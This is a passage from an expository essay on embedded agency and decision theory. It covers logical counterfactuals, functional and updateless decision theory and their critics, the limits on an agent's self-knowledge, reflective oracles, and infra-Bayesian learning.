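For agents that do know their code, Kocurek describes three kinds of theory on which some counterpossibles are true and others false. The first adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranks them by similarity to the actual world. In *Impossible Worlds* (1997), Nolan defends such worlds and argues that accepting them creates no great metaphysical or logical difficulties. The second extends causal models with nodes for mathematical facts, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. The third, from Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* (2021), treats supposing something impossible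 as changing how one interprets words. To suppose that 7 + 5 is 13, for example, one considers ways of using the symbols that would make "7 + 5 = 13" true.

Kocurek uses this last approach to answer the worry about probabilities. Within the supposition, the agent may use "not" in an unusual sense and be certain of both a sentence and its negation. A theorist who describes the agent using the ordinary "not" can still assign the agent probabilities that obey the usual laws.

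This makes logical counterfactuals more respectable, but it doesn't settle what the twin should expect. In some impossible worlds where the function outputs "defect", both twins defect and she gets $1,000. In others, it outputs "defect" in one room and "cooperate" in the other, and defecting could get her $1,001,000. Her choice therefore depends on which worlds count as more similar to the actual one. Kocurek doubts that one similarity ranking works in every case. He suggests tailoring rankings to applications, or letting artificial agents learn which rankings earn them the most. An agent that learned by random exploration could easily end up with CDT's values, as the one in Newcomb's problem did.

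### Approximate copies

Suppose the agent plays the same game against an approximate copy of herself. In a hundred earlier games, their choices matched ninety times. Let $c$ be the amount by which the copy's probability of cooperating rises when the agent supposes that her function outputs "cooperate" instead of "defect". Then

$$\text{value of cooperating} - \text{value of defecting} = \$1{,}000{,}000 \times c - \$1{,}000,$$

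so an FDT agent cooperates if $c$ is more than one in a thousand.

If the copy runs the same function on hardware that reverses the answer in one game out of ten, its probability of cooperating is 90% when the output is "cooperate" and 10% when it is "defect". That makes $c$ 0.8, and cooperating is better by $799,000. If the copy instead runs an unrelated program, and the choices matched because both programs usually cooperated independently, then $c$ is zero and defecting is better by $1,000. The record of ninety matches is consistent with both cases. When Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent's control should fall as the correlation weakens, they are in effect asking how to set $c$.

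Counting similarities between another program's code and the agent's doesn't help much in telling whether the two will give the same answer. The other program could be identical except for one extra line that makes it defect only in this game, or it could share no code with hers and still always give the same answer. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

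An experimenter also could not measure $c$ with the causal tests that look for agents by changing mechanisms. Rewriting the agent's decision rule would not change her twin in the next room, so the test would find no connection even between exact copies. Paying both twins to change their rules would change both, but it would also work on two strangers, so the result would not show that the twins are connected.

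In FDT's formula, $F$ is the output for one model of the world and one set of observations. Even twins who are exact copies see slightly different things if they are in different rooms, so strictly speaking they evaluate the function at different inputs, and the two outputs are separate mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar distinction in their version of the smoking lesion. People with the lesion enjoy smoking, people without it mildly dislike it, and the model has a separate node for each set of preferences. Supposing a different output at one node does not change the other.

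If different preferences are enough to give two agents separate nodes, it isn't obvious why different views from the window wouldn't be. But then FDT would recommend defecting against almost any real twin. Someone has to decide which differences to ignore. This is the boundary problem again, since it amounts to deciding which processes in the world the agent should treat as itself.

### Objections from philosophers

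The recommendations that bother critics most are about agents who can already see how things stand. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees both full. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. Under FDT, she sets her function's output for the case where she sees a full box, and this affects whether she sees one. If she would take both on finding the second box empty, leaving the $1,000 behind is worth

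$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times \$1{,}000 = \$990{,}010$$

and taking both is worth

$$0.01 \times \$1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times \$1{,}000 = \$11{,}000.$$

So she leaves the $1,000 behind, although she can see that taking it would make her richer.

Schwarz calls advice like this insane. In his example, a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the victim. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz replies that this agent has already been threatened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most.

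Defenders of FDT answer that following MacAskill's principle can leave an agent with less money. Suppose a good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. The predictor pays up only if she expects that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who follows the principle won't pay after losing, since by then paying only costs the agent a dollar, and so never collects after winning. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average.

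Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks the right test is how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He expects selfish CDT agents to do better on that test. A designer could also get the benefits of refusing blackmail by building a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying. He admits that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like it practically never arise.

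In another of Schwarz's cases, having children would make a man miserable, but he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So he has children, though a CDT agent in his place would not. A reader objected that if fathers and sons always decided alike, an FDT agent could never be in this position, because some ancestor must have existed without such a father. Schwarz replied that the dependence is only probable. The case seems to be a problem for FDT if the father's and son's decisions count as the same computation, but FDT doesn't yet have a rule for determining whether they do.

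Schwarz also points out that when an FDT agent evaluates refusing to pay, it mostly considers situations in which it isn't blackmailed and so never refuses. Whoever is right about blackmail, the resulting value therefore doesn't measure what would happen if the agent refused now. In cases like this, FDT gives the agent a way to choose by replacing the counterfactual about its action with a claim about a policy.

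### The card game and updateless decision theory

Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show why one might want to evaluate policies. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low. Bob's payoffs make it best for him to state his true belief. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

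Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, $p$ is 0 and she loses nothing, which looks like the obvious choice. But if she would always show a low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. Her loss depends on her whole policy:

| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a low card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
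| Show only a high card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

Under every policy, Bob's probability averages one half over the two cards. Alice loses the square of that probability, so she does best when it is the same for both cards. Before drawing, she would therefore want to commit to hiding every card. Once she holds the low card, she can justify hiding it only by considering what would have happened if she had drawn a high one. Demski and Garrabrant call this an observation counterfactual.

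Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to before observing anything. A UDT agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its original prior and follows it from then on. In the card game, it hides the low card and accepts the loss of 25 cents. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that, like UDT, compares policies instead of single actions.

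UDT only makes sense if the earlier self could foresee every situation. A Bayesian prior that already contains all possibilities allows this in principle, but an embedded agent sometimes has to think of new ones. Suppose Alice draws a joker, which she didn't know was in the deck, so her policy has no entry for it. She can ask what her earlier self would have committed to if it had thought of jokers, but the answer depends on how likely they seemed compared with other cards, and her earlier self had no opinion about that. If she makes up a probability now, she already knows which answer would suit her, because she has seen the joker.

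Mathematical knowledge creates a similar problem. An agent that ignores everything it has learned since the beginning also ignores what it has worked out about its own code and other people's reasoning. But UDT gives good results only if Alice has accurate beliefs about how Bob responds to a policy, and she had to reason to form them.

### Two ways to avoid logical counterfactuals

The researcher Jessica Taylor thinks no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals is possible. She imagines a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that it outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken action Y. To make sense of that, it has to imagine a world in which A outputs Y, and reasoning about such a world eventually leads to a contradiction.

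One of Taylor's alternatives is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. While deciding, the robot doesn't yet know what it will do, so it can consider ordinary "if … then" statements about X and Y and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. These are the material conditionals that proof-based agents use, and they are open to the same spurious proofs. They also stop being useful once the robot has run its code and chosen X, because every conditional about Y is then trivially true. Taylor considers this a kind of relativism, in which an observer who has computed more than the agent can't easily say whether the agent chose well.

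Taylor now prefers the other alternative, in which an agent's policy determines which source code it has. If the robot had taken Y after reading its code, it would have been a different robot with different code, say code B, and code B is what it would have read. No world in this account contains a contradiction. Spurious proofs also no longer apply, because they start from the fact that code A outputs X, and a robot that took Y wouldn't have code A. This resembles Schwarz's suggestion that an agent suppose it is a different kind of agent, but Taylor applies the idea to an agent that has read its code.

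The supposition also changes the past, because if the robot has different code, its programmers must have written something different. A critic of the proposal argued that the most probable world in which they did so may be very unlike the real one. Suppose the robot has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To value going right, it imagines worlds in which someone built a robot that goes right despite that experience. If one in ten of these worlds yields 100 for going right and the rest yield 5, the expected value of going right is 14.5, and the robot goes right.

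Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals are no better off. She thinks it is even stranger to suppose that a program that maximizes money outputs the worse option than to suppose that one isn't such a program. That may be so, but it doesn't stop the robot from going right. She also compares the difficulty to the smoking lesion, since in both an action becomes evidence about what sort of agent one is. She acknowledges that the theory still needs working out.

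### Whether there are correct counterfactuals to find

Demski and Garrabrant remark that stating a decision problem already leaves a hole for the agent, and this applies to FDT and UDT as well. Whoever draws FDT's graph or lists UDT's policies and their results has decided which parts of the world vary with the agent's choice. Demski and Garrabrant say that it doesn't seem hard to write down correct counterfactuals from outside the world, but that an agent inside it can't observe how the world depends on the agent. They also ask whether any correct counterfactuals exist.

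There is a reasonable case that there are no facts about what would have happened if one's decision procedure had given a different output. An agent takes only one action, so it never observes anything that directly contradicts a claim about the others. CDT and FDT agents can agree about everything that happens in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about what would have happened. General principles don't settle the disagreement either. Defenders of CDT often say that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this compares actions while holding the contents fixed, which already assumes CDT's counterfactuals. FDT's version of the principle holds fixed the link between choice and prediction, and favors taking one box.

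An agent that thinks the ten-dollar bill is worthless is making a mistake. A designer could show this by replacing it with a different agent that collects the $10. This test is objective, but the agent can't run it on itself because it requires replacing the agent from outside. The result can depend on when the designer makes the switch. In Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box do better if they are installed before the prediction, and agents who take both do better if they are installed afterward. Much of the dispute between FDT and its critics is about which of these comparisons matters, but in the five-and-ten problem both favor taking the $10.

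Demski and Garrabrant allow that counterfactuals may be subjective, invented by the agent. They don't think this removes the puzzle, because intelligent agents do make decisions and a theory should explain how. Yudkowsky and Soares lean toward a similar view when they compare an agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which the agent constructs from its beliefs and uses to choose. One of Schwarz's readers quoted Soares as claiming that all decision-making power "comes from the ability to induce contradictions". On this view, it is not a defect that a good agent's rejected options are impossible, since they are impossible because the agent rejects bad options.

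That can't be a complete account, since an agent that takes the five because of a spurious proof also makes its rejected option impossible. A good agent differs in that its notes about the ten are accurate when it uses them. A designer can check those notes by trying out another agent, but an embedded agent can't make that comparison when it writes them.

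## Models that must fit inside the agent and describe it

An embedded agent has to base its notes about actions it doesn't take on a model of the world. The model must fit inside the agent and also describe the agent, which is part of that world. Probably no model could do both and be exactly right. Yet most theories of learning assume realizability, meaning that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to what the other players will really do.

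### What Bayesian learning guarantees when every hypothesis is false

Bayesian learning guarantees something even without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of hypotheses as experts, whom the agent trusts according to their records. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $h(e)$ the probability that $h$ gives to a series of observations $e$. The agent's own probability for $e$ is a mixture of what the experts say:

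$$\xi(e) = \sum_h \pi(h)\,h(e)$$

Log loss measures how badly a predictor did. A predictor that gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened loses one bit, one that gave it 1/4 loses two bits, and the losses add up over a series. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so $\xi(e)$ is at least as large as any one of them, $\pi(h)\,h(e)$. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(e) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(e) \;-\; \log_2 \pi(h).$$

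The left side is the agent's loss and the next term is the loss of $h$. The agent's loss therefore exceeds that of $h$ by at most $-\log_2 \pi(h)$ bits, however long the series is. If the agent gave $h$ a prior of 1/1024, this bound is ten bits.

This derivation makes no assumption about where the observations come from. AIXI gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so its loss never exceeds that program's by more than $\ell$ bits, even if no program describes the world. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI needn't assume that the world is computable, only that the competing predictors are.

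### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

The bound compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, which may all be bad. Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that the probability of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. It starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In natural logarithms, every toss moves the odds by about 0.405, up or down:

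$$\log \frac{P(0.6)}{P(0.4)} = 0.405 \times (\text{heads} - \text{tails})$$

| Heads minus tails | Probability of the 0.6 hypothesis | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.7% | 0.403 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.538 |
| 10 | 98.3% | 0.597 |

Since the coin is fair, the log odds are as likely to go up as down. Such a random walk typically moves further from zero over time, but it keeps coming back and eventually passes any given level on either side. The agent therefore becomes almost certain of 0.6, later almost certain of 0.4, and keeps switching forever.

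It would be normal for 10,000 tosses to include 5,050 heads. The odds in favor of 0.6 would then be about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one, even though the observed frequency, 50.5%, is far from both hypotheses, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. The agent would have lost one bit more than the better hypothesis, as the bound allows, but about 266 bits more than someone who predicted 50% every time.

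These errors can cost the agent money. While it is nearly certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, it will pay 59 cents for a ticket that wins $1 on heads, though the ticket is worth only 50 cents. After it changes its mind, it overpays for tickets on tails. Adding the true hypothesis would fix this, even with a prior of one in a million, because the agent would typically come to favor it within about a thousand tosses.

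Demski and Garrabrant write that without realizability, an agent may also estimate averages and hidden variables badly and misidentify which things cause which. They add that the known guarantees about AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability. One such guarantee is that a version of AIXI that acts somewhat randomly will, in the long run, do as well as possible in any environment that behaves like a program with access to random numbers.

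Even realizability isn't enough for action counterfactuals. An agent that always takes the five-dollar bill never sees what it would get by taking the ten. If the ten is worth $10 under one of its hypotheses and nothing under another, experience never changes their relative probabilities, even though one of them is true.

### The limit of size

An embedded agent might lack a true and complete model because it is too small, because its predictions affect what it does, or because the predictor it would need is uncomputable. People often treat these as one problem, but they need different remedies. More memory helps if the agent is too small, and withholding a prediction from the agent helps if reading it would change what the agent does, but neither makes an uncomputable predictor computable.

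The size limit follows from counting states. Suppose the world consists of five bits and the observer is three of them. The world has 32 possible states and the observer has eight, so each state of the observer is compatible with four states of the world. The observer can't distinguish those four, whatever its three bits record.

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or by chance. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the result by saying that an observer can't tell two states of the whole system apart if both leave the observer in the same state, and that at least one such pair exists in any nontrivial case. The exception would be a world in which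 the observer's state determined everything else.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives a counting argument about a device that keeps track of which yes-or-no question it is answering. If the device can ask ten questions and might answer yes or no to each, there are 20 combinations of question and answer. To find out everything about its own questions and answers, it would need a separate question for each combination, such as "Am I asking question 3 and answering no?", but it has only ten questions. The same problem arises for any finite number of questions, but not for infinitely many.

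These results concern complete, exact knowledge of a state. They don't show that a small agent must have false beliefs about the world's laws, or even about its own program. A program can contain a full description of its own code by quining, because the code follows a pattern that the program can use twice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent much smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. It would have the right model in one sense. But Bayesian learning requires each hypothesis to give a definite probability to each observation, and this agent couldn't calculate those probabilities, so it wouldn't know how much credit to give the true hypothesis after an observation.

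### Predictions that the agent can read

Suppose an agent reads a prediction of which bill it will take, and always takes the other one. Every prediction it reads is false, however large the predictor's memory. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. The difficulty disappears if the predictor hides its prediction from the agent. It also depends on how the agent reacts, since an agent that takes the ten-dollar bill whatever it reads is easy to predict.

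In his general argument, Wolpert treats an inference device as a pair of functions on the set of all possible histories of the universe. The setup function $X$ gives the device's configuration, including the question it is to answer, and the conclusion function $Y$ gives its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. The device infers a quantity if, for every question of the form "Does the quantity have this value?", there is a setup such that the device answers correctly in every history containing that setup.

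No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" Answering yes is wrong because the device didn't answer no, and answering no is wrong because it did. In symbols, the setup would have to guarantee that $Y = -Y$.

The trick also works with questions that don't mention the device. In a deterministic universe, all the states in which the device is now displaying "yes" evolve into a fixed set of states tomorrow. If the device is asked whether tomorrow's state will lie outside that set, the correct answer is yes exactly when the device is displaying "no". Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in this limited sense, to think that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the future without error. The proof doesn't rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on the device's computing power, and the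 device fails even if its programmer typed in the right answer beforehand.

A similar problem arises when two devices are each meant to infer the other. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other.

1. If the first device can infer the second, it has a setup that guarantees $Y_1 = Y_2$.
2. If the second can infer the first, it has a setup for the opposite question, which guarantees $Y_2 = -Y_1$.
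3. Because the devices are distinguishable, some possible history contains both setups.
4. In that history, $Y_1 = Y_2 = -Y_1$, which is impossible.

If two devices are distinguishable, at most one of them can infer the other. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) explains that when they aren't distinguishable, one partly controls how the other is set up, and the theorem doesn't apply. Wolpert compares distinguishability to free will and half-jokingly calls the result a monotheism theorem.

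Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a conclusion close to Breuer's, that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. The proof is a diagonal argument, which turns a procedure on itself, as Wolpert's does. "Perfectly" means that the observer's reading is right whatever state the system is in. Without this requirement, an observer whose dial always pointed to "yes" would count as perfect about half the time. Aerts also assumes that an observer able to test for a property can test for its absence by swapping the meanings of yes and no.

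### What these theorems leave open

These results all concern certainty in the worst case. Wolpert requires a guaranteed answer to any question a "malicious demon" might choose, but he notes that we often care only about a particular set of questions. For any given quantity, some possible device infers it.

He also has a result about partial accuracy. He scores a device 1 on a question if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than guessing, then averages over the questions. If two devices each have two equally likely setups, and each device's setup is independent of the other's, the product of their scores can't exceed 1/4. Both can score 1/2, for instance if each always answers one of its two questions about the other device correctly and guesses on the second. Each is then right 75% of the time, so two agents can still know a good deal about each other.

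The theorems allow useful but incomplete self-models, which people have in abundance. A chess player may know that she usually opens with her queen's pawn and plays badly when she is tired, without knowing the state of any of her neurons. Demski and Garrabrant expect embedded agents to rely on such high-level models and say that we lack a good account of how these fit with more detailed ones, which may contradict them. An agent must also connect what it knows about itself by introspection with what it believes about physical things. One proposal is to add a separate "bridging hypothesis" about which part of the physical world is the agent, though Demski and Garrabrant doubt that babies learn this way.

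But a simplified model is usually false in its details, and an agent with only simplified models is in the same position as the one watching the coin. It may do well if one of its models is close to the truth, but the theorems about self-knowledge don't establish how close it can get.

Wolpert also points out that inference in his sense can't be used to work out what would follow from something that doesn't happen. A device gives correct answers about histories in which its setup occurs, and it gives none about a supposed event that those histories don't contain. His theorems therefore limit what an agent can know about its actual choice, but they don't show that it can't have a good theory about its other options.

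### Predictors that no computer can run

The computability limit would remain even if the agent had unlimited memory and never read its own predictions. Suppose a program predicts a sequence of zeros and ones. After each digit, it prints the probability, as a fraction, that the next digit is 1. Another program can use it to write a sequence:

1. Run the predictor on the digits so far.
2. If it gives 1 a probability of at least one half, write 0. Otherwise, write 1.
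3. Repeat.

The predictor never assigns a probability above one half to the digit that actually comes next, so its log loss is at least one bit on every digit. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, so no computable predictor learns to predict every computable sequence.

A mixture over all computable hypotheses learns every computable sequence, because one of its hypotheses predicts that exact sequence and the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most a fixed number of bits. No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so the mixture isn't computable. AIXI uses this mixture and considers only computable hypotheses, so it can't appear among its own hypotheses. For the same reason, two agents like AIXI can't have a grain of truth about each other, meaning that neither has the other's true policy among its hypotheses.

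An agent can avoid the limit by predicting fewer things. A mixture over short programs that take at most a minute per digit is computable, but computing it takes much longer, because that means running all of them. The agent can learn to predict those programs, but it is too slow to be one of them.

The same limit affects beliefs about mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant note that no computable distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. So if an agent's hypotheses are all computable distributions, they are all wrong about mathematics, and the agent's beliefs can swing wildly, like the beliefs about the coin, as it learns more theorems. Logical induction avoids this because it doesn't treat learning mathematics as ordinary Bayesian updating.

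### How a reflective oracle answers

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who could predict her opponent's throw would win, but both players can't do this at once. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, each program starts running the other and neither ever finishes. Game theory handles this with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game's equilibrium, each player throws rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, this works by telling the players what the others will do, whereas real players have to learn it.

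In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a way around this, called a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use that same oracle. Ordinary oracles, such as the halting oracle that Benson-Tilsen gave his agent, cannot do this. They form a hierarchy in which one oracle can answer questions about plain programs, a stronger one can answer questions about programs that use the first, and so on.

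A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program and a number $p$: does this program output 1 with a probability greater than $p$? The program may use random numbers and may call the oracle itself. If it always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below $p$, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer yes or no at random, with whatever odds make everything consistent.

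Consider a contrary program that asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than one half. If the answer is yes, it outputs 0, and if the answer is no, it outputs 1. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$. There are three cases:

- If $1 - r$ is more than one half, the oracle must answer yes, so $r$ is 1. But then $1 - r$ is 0, which is a contradiction.
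- If $1 - r$ is less than one half, the oracle must answer no, so $r$ is 0. But then $1 - r$ is 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If $1 - r$ is exactly one half, the oracle may randomize, and $r = 1/2$ is consistent.

The program therefore outputs 1 half the time. An oracle that had to give a fixed answer would have no consistent one, because its reply would jump from no to yes as the program's probability of outputting 1 passed one half. Randomizing lets the oracle say yes with any probability between 0 and 1, and one of those probabilities is consistent. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.7 instead, it would output 1 with probability 0.7 and the oracle would say yes 30% of the time.

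Other programs can use the oracle to find the exact probability that the contrary program outputs 1, but not which digit comes next. The oracle answers yes when queried whether that probability is above 0.49, and no when queried whether it is above 0.51.

A fixed-point theorem of the kind that guarantees Nash equilibria shows that one oracle can follow these rules for every program at once, even though the programs can query it about each other. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's behavior, though nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. Not all reflective oracles have this property, because for any probability distribution, however complicated, some reflective oracle makes it computable.

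### Agents that can learn about each other

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applies this to Bayesian agents. An agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can compute. For any prior over them whose weights a program can approximate from below, a program with the same oracle can compute the best policy under that prior. So the agent is no more powerful than the environments it has hypotheses about. Its hypotheses include environments that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others.

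This doesn't contradict the argument about computable predictors. A program can still try to write whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability, but it now needs the oracle to identify that digit. Whenever the predictor gives one digit a higher probability, the predictor loses at least one bit, and the loss bound limits how often this can happen on average. After that, the predictor gives each digit a probability of exactly one half, the oracle's answers are random, and the digits come to resemble tosses of a fair coin, so a prediction of one half is correct.

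According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, there is no convincing reason why a Bayesian player whose strategy is private should start by playing a Nash equilibrium. But if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, they learn, without being told what to expect, to play strategies close to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

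The result depends on all the players using the same oracle, an assumption that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* finds hard to justify. The rules for a reflective oracle guarantee consistency, but many different oracles satisfy them. An agreeable program, unlike the contrary one, outputs 1 if the oracle answers that it will probably output 1, and otherwise outputs 0. An oracle can be right about this program by always answering yes or by always answering no. If two players have oracles that differ in this way, each may be certain of something false about the other.

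The theorem also separates the agent from its environment. Other agents are part of the environment, but the agent's own action is an input to it, as in AIXI, so the agent can calculate the result of every option without predicting which one it will choose. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions too. An agent facing its twin would have a grain of truth about what the twin will do, but this wouldn't settle whether the agent should suppose that the twin's choice changes with its own.

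Demski and Garrabrant emphasize that these agents have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. They defend studying such idealized agents because a model nobody could run may still explain something about agents that exist. This model shows that an agent can be part of the world it has beliefs about without contradiction. But limit-computability doesn't give a real agent the oracle's answers by the time it has to act. An agent with limited memory and time has to use hypotheses it can evaluate, and all of them may be false.

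## Sets of probabilities in place of a single distribution

If all of an agent's detailed hypotheses may be false, the agent could use less detailed ones. The hypothesis "every second digit is a 0" can be true of a sequence that no computer could predict in full. The set of all probability distributions under which every second digit is certain to be 0 expresses this hypothesis and nothing more, whereas any single distribution also assigns probabilities to the other digits. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it in 1921 from risks with known probabilities.

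### Choosing by the worst case

Suppose an agent may bet on a coin and knows only that the probability of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A ticket that wins $1 on heads costs 45 cents, and so does a ticket that wins $1 on tails. The agent's expected gains, in cents, are:

| | Heads has probability 0.4 | Heads has probability 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket on heads | −5 | +15 | −5 |
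| Buy the ticket on tails | +15 | −5 | −5 |
| Buy both | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $C$ for the set of distributions, the usual rule is to choose the action whose worst expected value is highest:

$$\arg\max_a\; \min_{p \in C}\; E_p(U\,|\,a)$$

The agent buys both tickets. If it could have only one, it would buy neither. An agent that averaged over the set would instead give heads a probability of 0.5 and expect to gain 5 cents from either ticket. The worst-case agent's caution guarantees it an expected gain of at least the figure in the last column, wherever in the set the true probability lies. It also never pays more than 40 cents for a single ticket, while the agent whose only hypotheses were 0.4 and 0.6 would sometimes pay 59 cents.

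Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel extended this rule to agents that learn and act over time, and called the result infra-Bayesianism. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explains why averaging over the set isn't enough. A Bayesian agent that is wrong about one part of the world may also fail to learn about another part it could have understood.

For example, suppose a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses about a stream of binary digits. Under the first, even-numbered digits are 1 with probability 0.6 and odd-numbered digits are 1 with probability 0.2. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. In fact, the first hypothesis is right about the even-numbered digits, and every odd-numbered digit is a 1. Each odd-numbered digit multiplies the odds in favor of the second hypothesis by 4, while each even-numbered digit typically divides them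 by only about 1.02. The agent soon becomes almost certain of the second hypothesis, so it gives each even-numbered digit a probability of about 0.5 of being 1, when the correct value is 0.6. It needed a hypothesis that gives the even-numbered digits the correct probability and places no constraint on the odd-numbered ones, and expressing that hypothesis requires a set of distributions.

An infra-Bayesian agent can give ordinary prior probabilities to several hypotheses, each of which is a set of probability distributions. Its regret under a hypothesis is the gap between its worst-case result and the best worst-case result that any policy could get. It learns a class of hypotheses if its regret shrinks toward zero in the long run whichever of them is true. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers known regret bounds for worlds in which the next state depends only on the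 present state and the action. In these worlds, the agent knows only that the probabilities of the next state lie in certain sets.

### Updating without forgetting what didn't happen

An agent that updates each distribution in its set separately can abandon a good plan. Appel and Kosoy illustrate this with a guessing game in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two payoff rules applies. Under the copying rule, it gets 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. Under the reversed rule, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

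When the coin lands tails, the agent loses nothing by saying "tails". What it should say when the coin lands heads is less obvious:

| Plan | Copying rules | Reversed rules | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that landed up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers always to say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent then considers only what can still happen, saying "heads" yields 1 or 0, depending on the rules, and saying "tails" yields 0 or 1. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

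Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy solve this by having the agent remember what it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails. That was 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, under the copying rules and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, under the reversed rules. Adding these amounts to half of what the agent can still get reproduces the figures in the table, and the agent says "tails". An infra-Bayesian agent therefore stores with each distribution a constant for the value of what didn't happen, and multiplies the distribution by the probability of what did. Kosoy acknowledges in the interview that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in other terms.

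Like an agent that follows updateless decision theory, this one sticks to the plan it would have made in advance. Its behavior is also odd in the same way as in the example of Alice's low card, because what it says after the coin has landed heads depends on what it would have received for tails.

### Making wrong predictions too good to be true

The worst-case rule also gives an unusual treatment of predictors. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong. The agent's hypothesis contains two environments, one in which she predicted one box and one in which she predicted two. In either one, taking both boxes would pay more. Diffractor and Vanessa add an imaginary rule that an agent gets an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if it ever does something other than what was predicted:

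| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Two cells of the table are impossible, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma with exact copies, but here they are never the worst case, so the agent ignores them.

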